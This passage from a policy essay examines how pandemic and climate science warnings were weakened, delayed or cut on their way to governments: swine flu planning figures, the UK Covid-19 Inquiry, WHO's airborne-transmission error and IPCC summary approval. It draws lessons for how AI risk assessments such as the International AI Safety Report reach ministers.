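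If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They are surely not independent, and the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than its other example, a million deaths. But a minister who saw these figures should ask whether the experts had considered what their estimates implied together.

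Supporters of numerical ratings can reply that a government cannot avoid estimating likelihood, because ministers' decisions about how much to spend on a risk imply a view of how likely it is. That view is harder to challenge if nobody writes it down. Officials already put the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25%, and they score terrorist attacks that have never happened in the form they describe. They also rate their confidence and draw lines on the chart to show the uncertainty in each score.

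Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with large consequences, giving figures where they can. They also suggest that each member of a group write down an estimate before any discussion, so that the group doesn't converge too early. Giving numbers also helps ministries notice disagreements they may miss if they both write "uncertain". If one ministry puts h at 5% and another at 60%, they can ask which experiment would settle the matter.

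The case for numerical ratings is stronger for events than for trends. An AI-assisted biological attack would be a distinct event, so officials could rate its likelihood over the next two years now, perhaps as a range from 1 to 3 with low confidence. The government's objection to probabilities applies well to AI's effect on people's ability to think for themselves, which would not happen at a particular time. Loss of control could be an event or a trend. An AI system escaping and shutting down a power grid would belong on the register, while a society gradually handing its decisions to AI would belong in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

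## How pandemic warnings were lost or distorted

Pandemics have tested whole science advice systems twice since 2009, which no disaster caused by frontier AI has yet done. Afterwards, official reviewers read the documents and questioned the people involved. Their reports usually show where a warning went wrong. The British reports also show that a remedy for one failure contributed to the next.

### The swine flu forecast that was not a forecast

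In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", emerged in Mexico. Early reports suggested that it killed a large share of the people who caught it there. British scientists drew up planning figures for hospitals and emergency services, which the government published in July. The reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths in the UK, where the virus had killed 457 people by March 2010.

*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) reviewed the response for the UK's four health ministers. England's chief medical officer had taken great care to tell journalists that the "reasonable worst case" figures were for planning, and some reported this responsibly, but the impression still spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Hine thought the term was partly to blame because it sounds like something fairly likely.

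The figure was also weak, for two reasons. Scientists could not tell how deadly the virus was because they did not know how many people had caught it. Most cases were mild and never reached a doctor. If ten people die among 1,000 known cases, a virus seems to kill 1% of those it infects, but if 50,000 people actually had it, the true rate is 0.02%. (These numbers are invented.)

The planners had also made a pessimistic assumption about every quantity at once. Suppose the death toll depends on how many people fall ill, how many of those need hospital care and how many of those die, and each quantity has a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as the planners assume. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are that bad is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The real chance would be higher, because a more severe virus would worsen more than one quantity at once. Several of the people Hine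 interviewed objected to combining pessimistic assumptions in this way, but nobody seems to have argued persuasively for alternative scenarios at the time.

The response cost £1.2 billion, more than half of it spent on preparations before the outbreak, such as vaccine deals and stockpiles of antiviral drugs, according to Williams (2010). One vaccine maker had agreed to a clause that let the government stop buying, but another had refused. Hine still judged the response "proportionate and effective". A mild outcome doesn't show that preparing for a severe one was a mistake, and ministers had to order vaccine before anyone knew how bad the virus was. She recommended that ministers in a future pandemic consciously choose whether to prepare for the worst case or the most likely one, and change course as evidence comes in.

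British officials have avoided the same mistake with AI by not giving it a score, so newspapers have no official death toll to misreport. But the press release for the November 2026 warning about self-improving AI dropped the words "highly uncertain". Andy Burnham, the prime minister who issued it, was health secretary during the swine flu pandemic. It is not yet known whether the warning was too strong.

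### A plan for the wrong disease

The pandemic strategy that the British government published in 2011 was still its only one when Covid-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*).

Flu spreads so quickly that the planners did not expect to stop it. They concentrated on treating the sick, finding a vaccine and coping with the dead. In 2016 officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. According to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, the exercise was set in the seventh week of the response, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths possible. Participants could therefore practise coping with the peak, but not slowing the virus in the first week by finding infected people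 and tracing their contacts. Hallett found that Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand in a pandemic.

UK officials had considered new infectious diseases other than flu but expected any outbreak to be small. The 2017 public risk register described one with several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed about 230,000 people in the UK.

The officials had reasons for concentrating on flu, which caused all three pandemics of the 20th century. But two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad. South Korea, which had struggled with MERS in 2015, then built up its testing and tracing. In Britain, Hallett found, advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent, outsiders rarely challenged them, and "groupthink" often undermined the advice. Ministers did not question it enough either. The UK's reputation at home and abroad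 as one of the best-prepared countries in the world probably did not help.

Advisers distorted the warning when they turned the general danger of a pandemic into a plan for one disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that officials stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 risk register includes some linked scenarios, but the owner of each risk still writes one reasonable worst case.

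The register has a similar documented gap on AI. It covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, which officials already plan for, but not loss of control, and no emergency has yet shown how much that omission matters.

### The month after the alarm

On 30 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus, the strongest alarm its rules allowed. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in late December, but the procedures for declaring an emergency were "much too slow", according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). The report also found that too many countries then took a "wait and see" approach for a month instead of trying hard to contain the virus. UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* reported that the panel called February 2020 "a lost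 month".

Some governments had damaged their own pandemic warning systems. Canada, for example, had dismantled its early-warning system, according to Radio Canada International's *The world is unfit to prevent another pandemic* (2021).

In Britain, by contrast, officials received the scientific warning, but the people who could act on it did not at first treat it as urgent. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government assembles in a crisis, first met on 22 January, eight days before the WHO declaration. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported that the Inquiry also found that "misleading assurances" from the health department had made matters worse.

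Governments had some excuse for waiting. WHO advised against travel and trade restrictions when it declared the Covid-19 emergency, so closing borders meant going against its advice. The first emergency WHO had declared under the International Health Regulations was swine flu, which many people remembered as a false alarm. Many governments acted only after 11 March 2020, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, though that word had no legal effect.

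The Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the Independent Panel thought the pandemic had been preventable, and pointed to the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration. These countries are fairly convincing evidence that delay led to more deaths, but weaker evidence that the whole world could have stopped the virus, because some of them were islands or had recent experience of SARS.

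AI has no exact counterpart because no international body can declare an AI emergency. The closest documented delay is in Britain's National Cyber Action Plan, which ministers promised in April 2026 but had not published by the end of November.

### SAGE and the single agreed view

Hine also noticed that in 2009 modellers and public health doctors sometimes disagreed, and ministers had to settle the differences in meetings that should have been about what to do. She recommended a process that would give ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

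SAGE adopted her recommendation. In 2020 its written advice consisted of minutes that stated the group's consensus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025, the minutes therefore left out minority opinions that could have been significant. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised one of SAGE's subgroups, told the Inquiry that a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular policy. The minutes gave a level of confidence for only some findings. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that they should have done this routinely from the beginning.

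The Inquiry nevertheless concluded that the consensus method had been effective on balance. The main argument for it came from Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, who said that a prime minister who hears several scientific opinions will ask which one to believe and then rely on one person's view. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser and now head of the prime minister's AI Taskforce, also described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person, but this helped only the people who were in the room or got a note of what was said. Producing a consensus took two days at most, which the Inquiry considered worthwhile.

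The scientists also did not know what ministers wanted. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that his group had been slow to study a lockdown in detail because it was unclear whether one was politically acceptable. This is one of the more serious findings, because a group whose job was to advise on science guessed at the politics and left out an option. Advisers seldom heard what ministers had done with their work, and one of them said it often seemed to vanish "into a black hole".

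#### The doubling time

In the middle of March 2020, SAGE thought that cases were doubling every five to six days. By 23 March, the day Johnson announced a lockdown, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. The formula for how quickly a finding about AI goes out of date also applies to epidemics. At a doubling time of 5.5 days, an epidemic grows nearly sixfold in two weeks. At 3.5 days it grows sixteenfold, so ministers who used the slower figure would have expected about a third of the cases that were coming.

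Britain was testing few people, and data reached the modellers days late, which hid how fast the virus was spreading. BBC News reported that containment had failed by 12 March, but that experts did not advise a change of policy because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. According to BBC News, Vallance later said the scientists had been wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave.

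In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Ministers now receive much of their news about AI as doubling times.

#### The cost of a week

The Inquiry estimated that a mandatory lockdown on 16 March, a week before the actual one, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. That is 48% of first-wave deaths, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

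The figure matches a 2021 study by modellers at Imperial College London. They fitted a model of how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community to regional data, including hospital admissions and deaths, to estimate how fast it was spreading on each date. When they moved the lockdown a week earlier in the model, deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% range for the second number was wide, at 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down a week earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 people.

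If the epidemic had been doubling every 3.5 days until the lockdown, acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths by about three quarters. The model's estimate is lower, probably because people had already begun avoiding each other after Johnson asked them to on 16 March.

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, challenged the estimate by working backwards from the dates of deaths. He argued that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown took effect. If so, the model underestimates the effect of voluntary caution and overestimates that of the lockdown. The model also assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as thoroughly as they did a week later, when they were more frightened. It stops at 1 July, so it does not show whether people who escaped infection in the spring would have caught the virus the following winter.

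These are good reasons to treat 23,000 as a rough estimate, but they don't justify the decision to wait, because the Inquiry's criticism of the delay doesn't depend on a compulsory lockdown. It found that a lockdown might have been unnecessary if ministers had brought in voluntary measures before 16 March, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Wood's analysis, if correct, makes that more plausible. The Inquiry also rejected the claim that the March lockdown was wrong, Dawn reported, because by then the growth in infections would otherwise have led to an "unacceptable loss of life".

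It is harder to say who was responsible for the failure. SAGE had not recommended a compulsory lockdown on 16 March, so ministers would have had to go further than their scientists to impose one. In its March 2026 response, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". That failure did occur, but some of the advice was also late.

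AI advice has several similar, documented problems. METR's estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete has shortened from seven months to 3.6 months, so governments that planned with the old figure underestimated the pace of change, as Britain did with COVID-19 in March 2020. The *International AI Safety Report* describes rival views better than SAGE's minutes do, but it does not identify which contributors disagree or about what. It also receives little feedback, since hardly any government has publicly explained what it did with any of the findings.

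### An error that WHO passed on

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted a message on social media that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." WHO said the virus spread mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground quickly, and advised people to keep a metre apart, clean surfaces and wash their hands. In fact the virus also spreads in much smaller exhaled particles, which can stay in the air of a closed room for hours.

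The mistake was partly one of wording. In hospitals, "airborne" was a technical term for a few diseases, such as measles, and it triggered expensive precautions. WHO's advisers on infection control came mostly from hospital medicine and wanted firm proof before they used the word. Engineers and physicists who studied airborne particles thought the evidence was already good enough to justify precautions. The evidence was not conclusive either way, so it would have been accurate to say that scientists did not know whether the virus was airborne, but WHO stated as fact that it was not.

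National guidance reflected the same view. British hospital guidance recommended stronger protection at the start of the outbreak, but by the middle of March it recommended ordinary surgical masks for most care of Covid-19 patients and reserved masks that filter fine particles for intensive care and certain procedures. The change came before WHO's post but matched the advice WHO had already given to hospitals. A shortage of the better masks made that advice convenient, and it is difficult to tell how much the change was due to the advice and how much to the shortage. The British government's slogan for the public in the autumn of 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and "Fresh Air" was not added until the spring of 2021.

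In July 2020 more than 200 scientists published an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. WHO responded within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated places. The CDC, the American public health agency, posted a page about airborne spread in September, withdrew it three days later and restored a more cautious version in October. WHO changed its public advice to include inhaled particles at the end of April 2021, and the CDC listed inhalation first in its own advice a week later. In December 2021 WHO began to say plainly that the virus was airborne, 21 months after it had denied this.

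Some national advisers did not wait for WHO. In February 2020, Japanese scientists traced clusters of cases and found that many began in stuffy, crowded rooms. By March the government was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. The Japanese advisers had not settled the physics of how the virus spread, but they had their own data and did not have to adopt WHO's conclusion. In Britain, SAGE set up a subgroup on how the virus spread in buildings. Its chair, the engineer Catherine Noakes, told the Inquiry that the Cabinet Office sent requests with "almost impossible timescales".

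Unlike in the pandemic, there is no documented case in AI of an international assessment denying a real danger and governments copying the denial. The nearest case is the US National Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus, which was correct when it was made but has since gone out of date. A mistake could still be copied, because the same few dozen scientists work on several of the main documents and most governments have no test results of their own to check them against.

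### How much the structure of advice explains

Sheila Jasanoff, who disputes the idea that science and policy are separate stages, and Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell led a comparison of how more than a dozen countries with very different advisory systems responded to COVID-19. In their interim report of January 2021, they concluded that good science advisers are not enough for good policy, and that it mattered more whether citizens already agreed about who should decide and whom to trust. They sorted countries into three categories: control, such as Taiwan; consensus, such as Germany; and chaos, such as the United States. These categories are somewhat circular, since a country counts as chaotic partly because its response was, but the experience of individual countries supports the general point.

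Sweden gave its Public Health Agency an unusually strong position. By tradition and law, ministers do not interfere in an agency's individual decisions, and during the pandemic the government largely followed the agency and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Both relied mostly on voluntary measures. In 2022, Sweden's official pandemic commission broadly supported the reliance on voluntary measures, but concluded that the government had acted too late in the first weeks and had depended too much on one agency's judgement.

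Denmark also had a respected health agency, but in March 2020 its prime minister went further than the agency advised and closed schools and borders. By the end of the year Sweden's Covid death rate was about four times Denmark's. The gap narrowed considerably over the next two years, and by several estimates Sweden ended with one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe. The structure of advice explains why Swedish ministers were less likely to overrule their experts, but it doesn't show whether the experts were right.

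Germany had the same advisers in its first two waves of Covid-19 but very different results. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal agency, collected the data, and prominent virologists explained the science to the public. About 9,000 people had died by the summer of 2020, far fewer than in Britain. In the autumn the warning reached everyone involved, but the decision to act on it was delayed. Angela Merkel, the chancellor, wanted tighter restrictions and needed the agreement of 16 state leaders, who refused. On 8 December the national academy, the Leopoldina, called for a strict lockdown, which began eight days later. By the end of February 2021 about 70,000 people had died.

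New Zealand resembles Britain more closely. Like Britain, it had a chief science adviser and a senior health official who briefed the prime minister. With about 200 known cases and no deaths, its government locked the country down on 25 March, two days after Britain. By the end of the year about 25 people had died. Part of the difference is luck and geography, because the virus arrived later on remote islands with few travellers. But scientists there had also argued openly for eliminating the virus, and ministers accepted that as the objective, which was clearer than any British advisers had.

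The four nations of the UK provide the best test because SAGE's advice was available to all of them. Each then set up its own group to interpret it. The table uses the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account.

| | Body that interpreted the advice | Began work | Own modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | SAGE | 22 January 2020 | Available from the start |
| Wales | Technical Advisory Cell | 27 February | Funded from June |
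| Scotland | Covid-19 Advisory Group | March | From May |
| Northern Ireland | Strategic Intelligence Group | 27 April | Group formed at the end of March |

Until they had their own models, the Welsh government used about 5% of UK estimates as its own and the Scottish government scaled down a British model. That was good enough for the first lockdown, according to Scotland's chief statistician, but it could not show whether the epidemic was following a different course in Wales or Scotland. Setting up a new advisory group did not guarantee that anyone senior would listen to it. In Scotland, the chief medical officer attended only eight of the group's 40 meetings in 2020.

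Northern Ireland's group started late because the health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, was ill from 12 February to 23 March, and nobody else set it up. Until the group started, no one had summarised SAGE's papers for Northern Ireland's ministers. The structure explains this failure, since the whole process depended on one person.

New Zealand has already had a similar gap in AI advice, as it had no prime minister's chief science adviser when the first International AI Safety Report came out.

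## How climate findings are softened or shut out

Climate assessments take years, whereas advisers in the pandemic had days to agree on what to tell ministers. Governments take part at almost every stage of a climate assessment, and their objections can soften a finding before publication. A government can also shut out a finding later by dismissing the scientists who would explain it at home, as the United States has done since 2025.

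### Approving a summary line by line

A full IPCC report can run to more than a thousand pages, so the IPCC also publishes a summary for policymakers, which ministers, journalists and treaty negotiators are far more likely to read. Governments "accept" the full report, which under the IPCC's rules (2012) means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. They "approve" the summary, which means that their delegates agree on every line with the scientists who wrote it. The IPCC (2024) argues that line-by-line approval makes the summary clearer, and that the scientists' presence keeps it consistent with the full report.

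Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report and send written comments on a draft summary, which the authors revise. Delegates then meet for about a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on observation of these meetings between 2014 and 2022. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors judge whether each change fits the full report. If a few delegations object, they talk to the authors at the back of the room. If many do, they form a "contact group", co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If the objections continue, the IPCC can record them in a footnote, or the delegates can agree to delete the sentence.

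Supporters of this laborious procedure expect that governments will find it hard to dispute the summary after agreeing to every sentence, especially in negotiations under the UN climate treaty. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. Objecting alone is also uncomfortable. In 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it would have been the only country named in a footnote, according to *The Politics of Approval*.

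In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, an American scientist who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, said that authors can move findings into or out of the summary, but governments have a "one-way valve" and can only move them out. He gave this as the reason IPCC findings sound so carefully worded. His description slightly understates governments' influence, because they can and do persuade authors to add material from the full report.

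Some governments also use the procedure far more than others. About 30 of the hundred or so that attend do most of the talking. In the sessions on the IPCC's three main reports of 2021 and 2022, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the EU and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries send a single delegate, so they cannot take part in two contact groups that meet at the same time.

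### Berlin, April 2014

In April 2014 delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on mitigation, or ways to limit emissions. Governments were due to agree on a new climate treaty in Paris the following year, and many wanted to keep out of the summary anything that could weaken their position there. IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the week in detail.

Some changes did little harm. The draft stated with high confidence that more than half of the CO2 emitted between 1750 and 2010, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dated from the last 40 years of that period. China asked how the authors could be so confident when emissions from forests and other land use were so uncertain. The authors explained that their confidence applied to the general statement and not to the exact numbers, but they gave way. The final version omits the tonnages and has "about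 half", which is close to the 55% implied by the draft's numbers.

The main dispute was over the authors' decision to sort countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Their graphs showed that rich countries' emissions had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. They argued that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Opponents, many of them developing countries, replied that sorting countries by their income at one date biased the results and that income does not "capture history". They also feared negotiators would use the groups in the treaty talks.

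A contact group argued about this over three days. On the last day the authors offered to keep nearly the same groups and drop the word "income" except in a footnote, but several countries refused that as well. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the session, proposed deleting the figures, and the delegates agreed. They removed four figures, including one that grouped emissions by region, and then the accompanying paragraphs. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed keeping references to the chapters where readers could find the material, so the delegates deleted those too. Germany tried and failed to restore a sentence from an earlier draft stating that ten countries produced about 70% of CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The deleted figures all remained in the full report.

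National Geographic (2014) reported that Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a lead author of the report, complained that delegates had cut almost 75% of the text in his section on international cooperation. Some of the press treated this as an attack on climate science in general. He protested in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he had criticised only the effect of approval on one section.

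### Three readings of the deletions

In July 2014 *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi saw the deletions as a defect in the process. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes Victor's objection that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists had agreed were robust. He would have liked a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists. The deletions mattered because the material showed why a treaty could not work without the fast-growing economies.

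Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought this complaint was too simple. They argued that insulating the authors from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy, according to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*. Approval gives governments a share in the text, and Dubash and colleagues considered it "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports".

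Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx defended the result as scientifically credible because the authors had kept the summary consistent with the full report. They compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators who choose the route. But Edenhofer also warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not get assessments of climate policies into approved summaries, as PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) reports.

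I find Dubash and colleagues more convincing about the cause and Victor about the harm. The delegates mostly disputed how countries were grouped, not the emissions data. Grouping countries by present income draws attention to recent growth, while grouping them by past emissions draws attention to historical responsibility, so either choice helps some countries in a negotiation. But instead of adding a second grouping, the delegates removed both the income figures and the regional one, so a minister who read only the summary could not learn which countries' emissions were rising.

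### Measuring what approval changes

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The researchers also examined all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. IPCC authors made 598 of these before the delegates met, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session were more likely to add examples or make a statement more relevant to policy.

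The table shows what happened to some politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in warming from decade to decade, including a supposed recent pause | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Total CO2 emissions and policy targets | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
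| Box on the climate treaty's objective | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

Governments usually lengthen a sensitive passage as they negotiate it. They delete text when they cannot agree, as they did in Berlin with the passages about which countries do what. Stavins's estimate of almost 75% is slightly higher than the 66% in the table, possibly because he compared different versions.

Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the working group behind the impacts summary, so his team was classifying changes to its own text. Word counts also miss a common kind of softening. *The Politics of Approval* reports that during the approval of the 2022 summary on mitigation, Saudi Arabia asked seven times for the word "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions. The word shifts attention from fossil fuels in general to those whose emissions are not captured, and it adds almost nothing to the length. That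 summary still grew from 31 pages to 53, and some governments may have wanted it to be too long to read.

A contested finding can survive if its authors prepare well. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the "carbon budget", the idea that total CO2 emissions largely determine how much the world warms. *Changing climate change* explains that review comments and rumours had warned the authors of the opposition, so they made sure they could support each sentence in their chapter. Delegates approved the passage last, at almost twice its original length.

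Governments also influence the text before the session, through its authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied 4,954 government comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. On average the authors acted on 31% of them, and 8% led to a deletion. A comment was more likely to succeed if more of the passage's authors worked at universities in the country that sent it. For example, British academics made up 12% of the authors responsible for a paragraph on energy demand, which raised a British comment's chance of success by about nine percentage points.

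The effect was weak or absent for authors employed by governments or companies, so Crippa and Bayer suspect that academics are thinking about research funding and appointments at home, and that governments do not need to press them. The cause is uncertain. In an experiment with 167 IPCC authors, the researchers changed the nationality attached to invented comments and found no such favouritism among academics, but the sample was too small to rule it out. Only 10% of the authors they surveyed regarded the summaries as purely scientific.

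### The Himalayan glacier error

Government delegates approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, but this does not catch errors in the chapters behind it. In 2007 the IPCC's report on climate impacts included a statement that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken it from a magazine article. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so fast. A reviewer for the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. Delegates never debated it, because it was not in the summary.

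The IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 still spread. John Kerry, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, repeated it in 2009 when arguing that climate change threatened national security. In India, whose rivers depend partly on the glaciers, the environment ministry published a paper that November by V. K. Raina, a retired government geologist, who found no abnormal retreat. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, called it "voodoo science". Raina understated the retreat, since most Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, but he was right to doubt the date. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly substantiated.

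The admission came two months after stolen emails between climate scientists were published. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* links both events to growing distrust and to the IPCC's decision to change its procedures. Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its August 2010 report recommended changes to the IPCC's management, communication, choice of sources and description of uncertainty.

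The IPCC started quickly, and by October 2010 it had adopted decisions on using literature from outside scientific journals, on uncertainty and on correcting errors in past reports. It added a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and new rules for preparing and reviewing reports that November, including provisions on approval sessions (IPCC 2011). It finished dealing with the review in June 2012, almost two and a half years after the admission, when it approved a communications strategy and further changes to the rules for its reports.

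The International AI Safety Report faces a similar danger with its sources. As Bommasani points out, it does not require peer review and relies on its writers' judgement of a source's originality, impact and openness about its methods. Requiring peer review would be impractical, because a paper on AI can be out of date before a journal publishes it. But without it, a weak claim can get in more easily, and few governments have the AI equivalent of India's glaciologists to catch it.

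### The American climate assessment

The United States also has its own climate assessment. A 1990 law requires the government to send one to Congress at least every four years, and a cross-agency federal programme compiles it. The fifth edition came out in November 2023 and described the effects of global warming on each American region.

In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 400 volunteers working on the sixth US National Climate Assessment, telling them that it was re-evaluating the report's scope. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had given a fuller reason two years earlier in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next presidency. He argued that research by the US Global Change Research Program, which produces the assessment, reduced a president's legal options when agencies make rules. He was objecting to science that a government cannot easily set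 aside, which is what supporters of IPCC approval hope for.

In July 2025 the Energy Department published its own review of climate science by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had chosen all five, who were known critics of mainstream climate science or policy. They concluded that warming caused by CO2 seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that American emission cuts would have an undetectably small effect on the world's climate. Wright accepted that climate change was real and said he wanted a more balanced debate. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency cited the review in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

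More than 85 climate scientists responded with a critique of over 400 pages, accusing the five of errors and of choosing evidence selectively. The National Academies funded their own assessment and finished it by mid-September, about six weeks after announcing it. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had become stronger since. The Republican chair of the House oversight committee questioned the Academies' impartiality. Their study of AI and biosecurity took much longer, at least 16 months, but the climate committee could draw on a literature that scientists had already assessed many times.

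Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued. A 1972 law requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership, meet in public and open their records, and the five authors had worked in private. The department replied that the law did not apply to them, then disbanded the group and argued that the judge had nothing left to decide. In January 2026 the judge ruled that the department had broken the law. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding the next month, but based the decision on legal arguments, not on the review. The criticism and the lawsuit may have contributed to that choice, although the agency may also have thought its legal case was stronger.

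In July 2026 the administration re-established the office it had gutted the year before, which produces the national assessment (Waldman, *The administration has a new climate change office*, 2026). It chose a well-known sceptic of mainstream climate science to lead the programme (SEJ, *White House Appoints Climate Science Critic To Lead Key Climate Program*, 2026). On 25 August the programme proposed to amend the fifth assessment by reframing its worst-case scenarios. The administration gave as its reason that UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible (SEJ, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, 2026).

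That reason has some merit, because the highest emissions scenario that climate scientists used for years assumed an enormous expansion of coal, and many of them had stopped considering it likely.

Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) warned in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that amending the assessment would weaken its role in federal policy and planning. Experts interviewed for Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) questioned whether the amendment was needed or objective, and whether it followed the government's strict rules for highly influential assessments. Former leaders of the programme defended the rigour of the original process in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026).

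A better reply, in my view, is that scientists had corrected the scenario themselves, and that such corrections usually reach officials through a new assessment. The administration had dismissed the people who were writing it. Revising a scenario also does not change the damage that warming has already done.

Some of the dismissed scientists have continued their work outside government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). But a federal agency can ignore an unofficial report far more easily than one the law requires.

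### Whether government approval would help the AI reports

Nobody approves the International AI Safety Report line by line, so in theory its writers have more freedom and the report has weaker backing. The climate record supports the point about freedom reasonably well. The UN Scientific Panel, which also works without government approval, could publish the US and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing power. Germany's sentence about ten countries, which failed to win approval in Berlin, was the same kind of statement. If the panel had needed every government's consent, either the United States or China could have held up the figures.

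Governments still shaped the International AI Safety Report by commissioning it, and its writers hedge heavily even without delegates to make them. The AI reports may also escape pressure because so little depends on them. Climate delegates fought over the income groups because a treaty was coming. If governments began to negotiate an AI treaty, they would have a reason to pressure the writers, whether or not there was a formal approval session.

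Without an agreed summary, each government also writes its own. The Australian industry ministry left biological weapons and loss of control out of its summary of the International AI Safety Report, and it did not need any scientist's consent to do so. In an IPCC session, the report's authors would at least have been present for any such cuts.

The second half of the trade-off, that approval gives a report stronger backing, is harder to confirm. In 2018 the United States approved an IPCC summary on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Weeks later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. A delegate's approval also does not seem to teach the rest of the government much. Britain helps to approve the summaries, but its MPs underestimate how urgently global emissions need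 to peak, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*.

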